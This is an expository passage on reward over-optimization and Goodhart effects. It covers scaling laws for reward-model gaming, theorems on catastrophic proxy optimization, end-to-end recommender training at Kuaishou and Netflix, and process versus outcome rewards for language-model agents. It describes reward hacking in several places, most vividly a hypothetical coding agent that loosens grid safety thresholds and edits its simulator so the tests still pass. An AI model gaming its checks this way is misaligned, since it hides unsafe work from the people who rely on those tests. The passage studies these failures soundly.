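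Normally distributed, independent error cannot explain the decline in true quality (V), because V would keep rising with the proxy score (U). Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimized answers no longer resemble those used to train the proxy. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent. The two explanations are compatible, because the proxy's error may be largest on unusual answers that are also bad.

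Gao and colleagues found one result that goes against the reply. Their language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level than the one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model more. This evidence is thin because they tested only two sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones, so we can infer little from the result about the much more capable models of 2026.

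Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A model can change in many ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing two runs of one method, but not for comparing different methods. The curves for the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

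### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments left open how the amount of human feedback affects the safe amount of optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published an answer in September 2026. The best achievable gain in the true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of pairwise comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

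The formula combines two limits. In the model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal values with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and nothing distinguishes the rest from average ones. A policy can at best find the top answer among those in the data that suit the question. If a share p of all answers suits a given question, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This is the same slow growth as in the example with 1,000 combinations.

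To use the law, a developer would increase the divergence K by the same amount as log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling M then allows about 0.7 nats more divergence. A smaller K misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to label M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Over the tested range, √(log M) rises by only 40% while M rises 500-fold. The results are therefore strong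 evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root.

The law describes the best result achievable with the data. The proof assumes a reward model that gives each answer's exact expected reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. Real reward models are less accurate, which is why true reward eventually fell in the 2022 curves. The experiments also selected among finished answers instead of training a policy, and they involved no human participants.

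In a system with several components, the data limit applies to the whole system. If the comparisons of final outputs have no more information to provide, training another component on the same reward model cannot raise that limit, though it can increase divergence.

### Large outcome spaces

The most pessimistic theorems concern agents that can produce a huge variety of outcomes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a designer who fixes a reward for outcomes in advance and an agent that maximizes it with full knowledge of its environment.

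The paper defines catastrophe with two reference points. The upper point is the value of the best behavior chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of the designer's preferences. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and does neither good nor harm. The lower point is the value reached when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to those preferences. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two points.

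To stay above the threshold, the reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. Since most outcomes are unattainable, the reward has to identify a long list of about 1/p acceptable fallbacks.

With illustrative values of 0.5 for the threshold and 0.01 for the lower reference point, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs about 290 kilobytes of information, which is easy to supply. If p is one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger totals because they think specifying one outcome might take terabytes. That estimate is for describing one exact future in full. Picking out some acceptable future may take far fewer bits,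 though nobody has measured how many.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's value gives no information about another's. An extended version lets outcomes within a known group share a value, but the groups remain independent. Real reward models generalize across outcomes much more than this, though not always correctly. The theorem further assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable.

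The result does not cover several common designs: rewards that designers keep correcting while the agent acts, training that judges actions directly, such as imitation of a human driver, and systems that developers stop training early and then deploy unchanged. Marklund and colleagues also prove that for any amount of information, however small, some reward and some limited degree of optimization will improve on the upper reference point. The danger they describe comes from extreme optimization of a fixed objective, and the theorem does not imply that end-to-end training of a translation system or a particle trigger will end in disaster.

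Their example of a coding agent shows why the limits of the search space matter. A power company rewards the agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. If the agent couldn't edit the simulator, the tests might catch the loosened thresholds.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), by the same researchers, proposes a more practical scale. It starts from the value the designer would get if no agent were deployed and measures how far performance falls from there toward the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does some harm on this scale but is far from catastrophic. The starting point alone is useful to someone choosing between training methods, because a system can fall well short of the best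 possible result and still be better than what it replaces.

### What the objective leaves out

In theory, optimizing a proxy can also cause harm without any random error. In a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the state of the world has several valuable features, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy includes only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because as long as one is above that level, the optimizer can shift resources from it to a feature the proxy includes.

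In an example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of 4.25. This is a loss if the starting point is (3, 3), which is worth 6, but a small gain if it is (2, 2), which is worth 4.

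Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that proxy optimization eventually does harm whenever a condition called compactness holds. It requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, ignoring any lower limits on the features. Neth objects that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example, yet optimizing from (2, 2) ends in an improvement, since beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem only guarantees harm if the lower limit of some omitted feature is low enough. The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm in such a world too.

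He instead proposes a condition called actual balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are today. The condition holds at (3, 3), since the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, and fails at (2, 2).

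Neth's condition is easier to apply than compactness. A developer can list what the final objective omits and ask, for each item, whether losing it entirely would make the system worse than the current one. For UniAD's path optimizer, staying on the road would have been on that list. Switching to end-to-end training can lengthen the list, because a component target may have protected something that the final objective ignores. The mapping target in Li and colleagues' planner provided this protection for road edges.

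The model does not include uncertainty, and its results concern only the long run. They do not establish how soon the decline begins, so they cannot show that a particular training run will reach it. The model also assumes that resources are tight, but a badly tuned system may have so much room for improvement that the counted and omitted features rise together for a long time.

### When end-to-end training increases optimization strength

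End-to-end training optimizes the final objective harder than separate training when the components interact and the training signal is clear enough for the optimizer to find good combinations. It also does so when it lets the optimizer control more of the system, especially a part that affects the measurement, such as the power company's simulator.

End-to-end training adds little optimization strength when the components' contributions are nearly additive or when most components stay frozen. The training signal can also be too weak to use, as in Glasmachers' stacked networks. A short run or a tight KL limit can keep an end-to-end system closer to its starting point than a long series of separate runs would. A long separate run can also over-optimize a component's target.

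Four test runs give a first indication of how much two components interact. Here a developer has an old and a new version of both the selector and the generator in the question-answering program, and people check a sample of the answers to estimate V. The numbers are invented:

| Selector | Generator | L (final objective) | V (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New | Old | 0.63 | 0.63 |
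| Old | New | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| New | New | 0.72 | 0.65 |

If the improvements were additive, the last row would show 0.65 in both columns. L is 0.07 higher, but V is no higher, so the interaction is in the error. Joint training would reward enlarging it. If V had also reached 0.72, the interaction would be a good reason to train the two components together. Confirming differences this small requires a large sample, and other versions of the components may interact differently.

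The developer can save checkpoints during the separate and end-to-end runs, then plot V against L for both, much as Gao and colleagues did for their two methods. If the points fall on one curve, end-to-end training has only moved further along it, and stopping earlier would give the same trade-off as separate training. If the end-to-end points have lower V at the same L, the joint search has found solutions that exploit the objective more, and stopping at the same L would not remove the difference.

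## Replacing a recommendation pipeline with one model

Companies that recommend videos can compare a pipeline with its end-to-end replacement by running an A/B test, in which they randomly assign some users to the new system and others to the old one, then compare what the two groups do. Netflix and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou have both used such tests to judge a single model that replaces most of a recommendation pipeline.

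### How a cascade drops good videos

A video app can't run its best model on every video for every request. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec*, describe the usual solution, a cascade of three stages:

1. Retrieval picks candidates from the whole catalog with fast, simple models.
2. Pre-ranking scores the candidates with a somewhat larger model and keeps the best.
3. Ranking uses the most expensive model to order the survivors.

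Engineers usually train each stage of the pipeline separately. Suppose the pre-ranker learns to predict clicks and passes on 50 of 1,000 candidates, while the ranker learns to predict a mix of clicks, likes and watch time. The pre-ranker places a documentary with a dull cover image 80th, so the ranker never receives it. The ranker would have put it first, and the user would have watched it to the end. This can happen even when both stages have the same target, because the pre-ranker is a smaller model and makes more mistakes.

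The loss is hard to see in the company's own data. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), a Netflix paper, points out that low engagement with an item may reflect filtering at an earlier stage as much as the item's quality, and proposes removing items from the candidate pool to measure their effect. *UniRec* (2026) checks more directly, by measuring the share of the ranker's top 10 that also appears in the pre-ranker's top 50.

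Engineers can reduce the mismatch between stages without merging the models. One method, COPR, trains the pre-ranker to reproduce the ranker's order. In the *UniRec* experiments, COPR brought the two stages into closer agreement than a method that trained both without aligning them. *OmniPreRank* (2026) describes another method, LCRON, which trains the cascade to raise the chance that the right items pass every stage.

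### OneRec and its preference score

Kuaishou's engineers went further. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), their cascade served hundreds of goals for users, creators and the business, and these goals intervened at different stages. OneRec replaces the cascade with one model that generates recommendations:

1. A separate program gives each video a code of three tokens, from coarse to fine, so that similar videos tend to share tokens.
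2. The model reads a user's history and writes the codes of suitable videos one token at a time, much as a language model writes words.
3. It first learns to predict the videos that the old cascade showed, which on its own would mostly teach it to imitate the cascade.
4. Reinforcement learning then uses a sample of 1% of users. The model generates 512 videos for each, and a reward model scores them.

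The reward model produces a preference score, p, for each pair of user and video. It also predicts individual actions such as clicks and likes. The engineers train p on all the actions at once:

loss = −Σₖ wₖ [yₖ log p + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − p)]

Here yₖ is 1 if the user took action k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight that the engineers give to that action. They present the score as a personalized alternative to adding up predicted actions with hand-tuned weights. But the loss is lowest when

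p = Σₖ wₖ P(yₖ = 1) / Σₖ wₖ

which is a weighted average of the probabilities of the actions. Suppose a long view has a weight of 3 and a like has a weight of 1. A video with a 60% chance of a long view and a 4% chance of a like then scores 0.46. If the weights are the same for everyone, as the formula indicates, only the probabilities are personal. The engineers still decide how many likes a long view is worth, so a human judgment of the kind that end-to-end training was meant to remove is now part of the final objective.

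OneRec also kept some other targets, so its training was only partly joint. One target rewards the model for generating valid codes, because after reinforcement learning more than half of the generated codes matched no video. The engineers first applied this reward to the five most probable of 128 candidates. The top five soon became 100% valid, while validity across all 128 rose and then fell. The model had learned to meet the target only for the candidates being rewarded. Applying the reward to five randomly chosen candidates instead raised overall validity to 95%.

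### Optimizing views alone

Before testing the preference score, the engineers trained OneRec on one simpler reward, the predicted probability that the user would view a video. They varied the number of candidates generated for each request and compared the results with the old cascade:

| Candidates | Reinforcement learning | Watch time | App stay time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
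| 32 | Yes | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | No | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

With 128 candidates and reinforcement learning, people watched for 5% longer in total but viewed 15% fewer videos, so the average view was about 24% longer. That could mean the videos were better or just longer. The engineers warned that longer watch time does not necessarily mean the recommendations are good.

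Most of the drop in views occurred without reinforcement learning, and the drop grew with the number of candidates. The system probably chose among the candidates by predicted views. If so, this is the best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues studied in language models, and it changed what people watched more than the training did.

In another test, the engineers trained the model on its own current outputs instead of the pre-trained model's. The predicted probability of a view rose by 5.6%, but the gain in app stay time rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. They attributed the difference to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

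Adding the preference score to OneRec raised app stay time by 0.26% on the main Kuaishou app and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. Watch time and the number of videos viewed also rose on both.

### The first online results

The main A/B test ran for a week on 5% of traffic. The engineers tested OneRec alone and a version in which the reward model chose among OneRec's candidates. The table shows the change from the old cascade:

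| Measure | Kuaishou, OneRec alone | Kuaishou, with selection | Lite, OneRec alone | Lite, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% in app stay time as statistically significant. By that standard, OneRec alone tied with the cascade on time spent, and it did worse on likes, follows and comments. This is still a considerable achievement for one model, especially since the engineers put OneRec's operating cost at 10.6% of the cascade's. But the gains Kuaishou advertised came from a two-stage system that generates candidates and then chooses among them.

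### From predicted reactions to real ones

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), published about two months later, described the reward model as susceptible to reward hacking. By then OneRec served about a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so the engineers could use users' real reactions to its recommendations as the reward.

They based the new reward on playing time. Raw playing time would favor long videos, so they compared each view with the same user's earlier views of videos of similar length:

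q = share of those earlier views that were no longer than this one

If someone watches a one-minute video for 45 seconds, and watched 16 of 20 earlier videos of about that length for 45 seconds or less, q is 0.8. Views with q in the top quarter of a training batch received +1, videos the user marked as disliked received −1, and the rest had no effect on training.

The next test compared the two rewards and a combination of them. All three versions also had a new, more efficient architecture, and the figures show changes from the first OneRec:

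| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stay time, Kuaishou | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| App stay time, Lite | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Watch time, Kuaishou | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Watch time, Lite | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Likes, Lite | +7.798% | +4.008% | +6.267% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
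| Comments, Lite | +11.284% | +3.958% | +7.002% |

Training on user feedback did better on app stay time than training on the reward model, but only by 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points, less than the 0.1% that Kuaishou counts as significant. Training on the reward model did much better on likes and comments. The engineers explain that the reward model's preference score includes likes and comments, while the new reward consists mostly of playing time. Each reward improved what it measured, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward model had been hacked or that direct feedback fixed the problem.

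The source of the training examples also mattered. When the engineers applied the playing-time reward only to videos that the old cascade had recommended, comments on the main app fell by 4.98% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.90%. When they applied the same reward to OneRec's own recommendations as well, comments rose by 6.39% and views by 0.72%.

### Whether app stay time is the goal

The V2 report says that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking. They do avoid one kind of error, in which a reward model predicts a long view that never happens. But a person may watch a video to the end and regret it, or keep scrolling because nothing good has appeared. If Kuaishou wants satisfied users, app stay time is only a proxy for that goal. It is a proxy even for long-term profit, since users who feel they have wasted an evening may leave.

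Kuaishou's tests also showed that time spent doesn't capture every goal. Without extra filters, OneRec showed more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's work. The engineers lowered the reward for such videos once they exceeded a set share of recommendations. Their exposure fell by 9.59%, while watch time and app stay time held steady, so the problem would not have shown up in the time measures.

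A more serious problem appeared when the engineers sent all requests from a small test group to OneRec-V2. App stay time rose by 0.405% on the main app and 0.958% on Lite, and comments rose by 29% and 17%. But views of cold-start videos, those with little viewing history, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. A company that shows far fewer new videos may lose creators it will need later, and a one-week test is too short to detect that. The test doesn't identify the cause of the drop, because the test and comparison groups differed in architecture, reward and the share of requests the model handled.

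The best evidence of a real benefit is seven-day retention, which was not part of the reward. It rose by 0.069% and 0.034% in the main V2 test, and Kuaishou counts 0.01% as significant. The engineers acknowledge that they still don't optimize long-term value directly. A developer could keep some users on the old system for several months and compare retention, survey answers and the number of active creators.

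### GenPage and the difference between one model and one objective

A Netflix homepage is a set of rows, such as "Continue Watching" or "Korean TV Shows", each filled with titles. Netflix used to build it with separate models for rows and titles. In *GenPage*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a single model that reads a user's history and generates the whole page. They hoped, among other things, to reduce misalignment between the objectives of different stages.

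After the model had learned to imitate successful pages, Netflix tried two ways of training it further. Both start from the company's existing reward system, which gives each title a value based on what the user did. A show the user watched in one night gets a high value, and a title the user saw and abandoned gets a negative one.

- Item-level training teaches the model to predict the value of each row and title separately. The sign of the value says whether the model should have chosen the item, and its size says how much the example counts.
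- Page-level reinforcement learning uses a second model to predict the total value of a page, then trains GenPage to generate pages with high predictions. This can take account of how titles affect one another, but Wang and colleagues say that it introduces a risk of reward hacking. They used a KL penalty to keep the pages similar to those that the reward model had learned from.

Only the item-level version had reached an online test. Over two weeks, the best of five variants raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24% (95% confidence interval 0.17% to 0.30%) and cut the time to produce a page by 20%. Wang and colleagues call this one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years.

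The result is good evidence for using a single model but provides little evidence about using a single objective. According to the paper, item-level training uses the same kind of target as Netflix's earlier ranking models. The new model also chose from rows and titles that existing production systems had selected, so part of the old pipeline was still in use. Much of the gain may come from better inputs. In offline tests, richer information about the user reduced the training loss by about 6.9%, while making the model 7.5 times larger reduced it by 1.3%.

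Developers can therefore choose the number of models and the training target separately:

| Models | What training rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several | A different target at each stage | Traditional cascade |
| Several | Survival of the right items through all stages | LCRON |
| One | A separate task for each stage | OneTrans-V2 |
| One | The value of each row and title | GenPage as tested online |
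| One | The predicted value of the whole page | GenPage with reinforcement learning |

*OneTrans-V2* (2026) uses one network for retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking but keeps a separate task for each. An extra loss trains the pre-ranking output to match the ranking output. The original complaint about cascades was that they discard items their ranker would have placed at the top. *OneTrans-V2* discards fewer of these items without using a single objective.

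OneRec is closer to a single objective, but its preference score rates one video at a time. Ten nearly identical videos could all score well, although few people would want to watch them in a row. Training on whole pages could correct this. In Netflix's offline tests, it made homepages more varied even though the reward did not include variety. It is unknown whether the pages were better, because Wang and colleagues had to evaluate them with the same reward model that had trained the system, an evaluation they call "largely circular".

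GenPage also changed the mix of titles people saw, including the balance between new and established titles and between shows and films. Nobody had asked for these shifts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the new model exposes faults in the old reward system that the previous pipeline had hidden.

### What a recommender exploits in its reward

Academic researchers often use a conventional recommender as the reward model for a language model. The recommender scores each item based on what similar users chose, and this score is called a collaborative reward. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found that this reward kept rising during training while accuracy fell. Their accuracy score, which is higher when the item the user chose ranks closer to the top, reached 0.041 out of 1 with the collaborative reward and 0.122 with a simple reward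 for naming the right item.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, investigated which part of the reward causes trouble. They split the score for user u and item i in two:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is the item's average score across users, and ε(u, i) is user u's score minus that average. Suppose a popular shampoo averages 5 and a rare one averages 2, and one user's scores for them are 5.5 and 4. The full reward is higher for the popular shampoo (5.5 versus 4), but the user-specific part is higher for the rare one (2 versus 0.5).

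They trained a small language model on each part separately, using Amazon data on beauty and sports products, and counted how many different items it ranked first for at least one user. The hit rate is the share of users whose actual next item appeared in the top 10:

| Reward | Beauty, different first choices | Beauty, hit rate | Sports, different first choices | Sports, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
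| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.8% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| User-specific part only | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| User-specific part, rescaled for each item | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

The random reward rules out reinforcement learning alone as the cause of the narrowing. The conventional recommender alone didn't cause it either, since it put 3,407 different beauty items first when it ranked the catalog directly. The narrowing appeared when the language model optimized against the recommender's scores. An item with a high average score earns a good reward for almost any user, so recommending it is probably the easiest way to raise the reward. Making the KL penalty ten times as strong barely helped, as the model still put just 847 different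 beauty items first.

For beauty products, the hit rate hardly changed, but the number of different products ranked first fell by more than a third. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this loss of variety. Whether to call it hacking depends on the goal. If a shop cares only about the next sale, concentrating on popular products may do it little harm. The case for calling it hacking is stronger for sports products, where accuracy fell too. The corrections restored variety, but in these tests neither raised the hit rate above its level before reinforcement learning. Removing the average also removes real information, since some products are popular because they are good.

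*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that improved on some offline reward measures but did not significantly change engagement in a commercial test. A later version, which ignored training updates where the reward model seemed unreliable, raised the three main engagement measures by between 0.27% and 0.43%.

### Better first results and worse candidate lists

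Many generative recommenders still pass their output to a separate ranker, which may need hundreds of good candidates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, tested what reinforcement learning does to these longer lists. They trained a language model on five public datasets, repeated the reinforcement learning three times on each, and recorded where the user's real next item ranked in the whole catalog. The results for office products were the clearest:

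| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near the top (NDCG@10) | 11.59% | 12.55% | 12.64% |
| Next item in the top 50 | 25.73% | 24.22% | 26.27% |
| Next item in the top 500 | 52.84% | 47.69% | 52.14% |

The loss appeared in all five datasets but was much smaller in the others, between 0.04 and 1.51 percentage points for the top 500.

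Chen and colleagues traced the loss to the way training penalizes plausible alternatives. Suppose someone who bought a printer buys paper next. Ink would also have been a sensible suggestion, but the data record only the paper, so training lowers the score for ink. Because all users share one network, the score also falls for similar customers who do want ink. When Chen and colleagues removed these penalties, the loss disappeared, but so did the improvement at the top of the ranking. When they kept only the penalties, the share of next items ranked in the top 500 fell by about 20 percentage points.

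They also proved that an exact solution to the intended training problem could not lower the expected hit rate at any list length. The harm therefore comes from estimating the objective with one recorded choice per user, rather than from the objective itself. As a remedy, they added a loss that preserves the original order of a sample of items that training did not otherwise score.

*GenRec* (2026), a paper from the Chinese retailer JD, reports a result that fits this pattern. Reinforcement learning without a check on relevance raised the reward scores but cut the top-50 hit rate from 71.9% to 69.8%. With the check, the hit rate rose to 72.5%, and a modified training method raised it further to 74.4%. In the online test, the final version increased transactions by 8.7%, compared with 7.3% for the model before reinforcement learning.

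### Why a separate selector still helps

OneRec's A/B test remains the strongest evidence for keeping a selection stage, since OneRec only tied with the cascade until a reward model chose its recommendations, and then clearly beat it. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a further gain on Kuaishou's live-streaming service from a related design, in which a reward model guides the generator as it produces recommendations. Over two weeks, this raised the click rate by 0.392% and watch time by 0.689%. Developers can also change the reward model's objective without retraining the generator.

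In OneRec, the generator and the selector optimize for similar scores, which largely removes the old conflict between stages. But the selector isn't an independent check on the generator, because it will tend to choose outputs that exploit the same errors in the scores that the generator learned to exploit.

A good selector may also reduce the gain from end-to-end training. In the tests that rewarded predicted views, reinforcement learning added 0.49 percentage points to app stay time when OneRec generated 32 candidates per request, but only 0.09 points when it generated 512. A company that can generate and score hundreds of candidates should therefore measure what selection achieves on its own before training the generator on the same reward.

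## Rewarding steps or outcomes in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many turns, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. When developers train an agent on an outcome reward alone, they score only the final result, much as Netflix's page-level training gave one score to a whole page of recommendations. This is a form of end-to-end training. A process reward brings back component targets by scoring individual steps, and these scores can disagree with the final result, just as word error rate can disagree with translation quality.

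### How one score trains every step

A common method for training agents on outcomes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A program or a judge gives each final result a score r.
3. The training code compares each score with the others in the group: A = (r − average score) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes every word of an attempt more likely if its advantage, A, is positive, and less likely if A is negative.

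Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.5, and each of the others has −0.5. The plan, search queries and answer in the successful attempt all receive 1.5, even if some of the searches were useless. A good search in a failed attempt receives −0.5. Useful searches appear more often in successful attempts, so these errors average out over many attempts, but long tasks need more attempts for this to happen.

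The method learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same score. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success.

A process reward adds a second term, so that the advantage of step t becomes

Aₜ = A + λ × Pₜ

Here Pₜ is the step's score relative to the scores of the same step in the other attempts, and λ is the weight the developer gives Pₜ. If λ is 0.5 and the good search in the failed attempt scores one standard deviation above average, its advantage rises from −0.5 to 0, so training no longer discourages that search.

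Step scores can come from people, from a model that acts as a judge, or from the outcome itself. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes an outcome-based method, Math-Shepherd, which completes a solution several times from a given step and checks how often the answer is right. Such a score estimates how much the step helps L, so it leaves out whatever L leaves out. A person who judges the step directly may notice some of what is missing.

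### From scripted pipelines to trained agents

*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes early agents as pipelines, in which developers wrote control logic that called a language model at fixed points. Some systems passed planning to a separate planning program, while others used prompts that made the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls. The developers' code handled memory by summarizing old conversations or storing them in a database.

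Developers have since moved these abilities into the model through training. Sang and colleagues trace the change in planning to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 learned when to call tools. MemAct treats memory as another tool, so the model learns what to store and when to retrieve it. Google's first research agent searched and wrote reports through an engineered pipeline, while OpenAI built its agent by training a version of o3 to do the whole job.

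Sang and colleagues say that trained agents work more consistently on long tasks and adapt better to surprises. Their survey does not isolate the effect of training, because the newer agents also had stronger underlying models. They also caution that on the open web, an outcome reward may reinforce a false connection that happened to lead to the right answer, and that nobody has a dependable way to score insight or critical analysis in a research report.

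### Early experiments in mathematics

The first careful comparison of the two rewards for language models used school arithmetic. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters at DeepMind. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. For problems with a right answer, human raters also checked whether any step of the reasoning was wrong:

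| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answer | Right answer with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from an outcome-trained reward model | Same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written steps, then rewards from a step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
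| Human-written steps, then rewards from an outcome-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers as training on human-written steps, but more flawed reasoning. If the goal is to teach children arithmetic, a correct answer with a false explanation is a failure that the final-answer score would not detect.

The reasoning figures are rough. Each comes from 200 problems, and the 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% or as high as 31.7%, depending on whether two raters or only one must mark an error for it to count. The gaps of less than a point at the bottom of the table mean little.

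Outcome-trained reward models did surprisingly well at reducing reasoning errors. Uesato and colleagues found that these models' predictions agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the outcome labels used to train them. They cautioned that this might be specific to the dataset.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, choosing from 100 solutions this way solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an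 outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with identical solutions, using their large reward model instead of humans to label them. Reward models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data, and their advantage grew as the models chose from more solutions. Picking the best of 1,860 solutions amounts to a KL divergence of about 6.5 nats, so the step-trained model still performed well under fairly strong selection.

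But Lightman and colleagues used both reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presented process supervision as a way to train models to reason in ways people would approve of. It also described a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that step labels produce a better reward model for choosing among solutions. Training a model on the step scores would give it many more chances to exploit their errors than selection does.

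### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite course in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, was rewarded for getting the final answer right and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Answers were checked against a known answer or by running code on test cases. The model was trained with GRPO and attempted each question 16 times. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

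DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or outcomes. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, models learned to exploit these reward models in large-scale training, and retraining them took a lot of computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek also abandoned early attempts at process rewards, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts. DeepSeek wrote that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and that using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

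The difficulties with steps are specific to process rewards. A mathematician may try an idea, find that it fails, and learn something from the failure. A step judge has to decide whether that attempt was a mistake. Reward hacking, on the other hand, depends more on whether the reward comes from a learned model than on whether it scores steps:

| | Fixed program | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the outcome | Answer matching, unit tests | Helpfulness reward model |
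| Scores each step | Proof checker | Process reward model |

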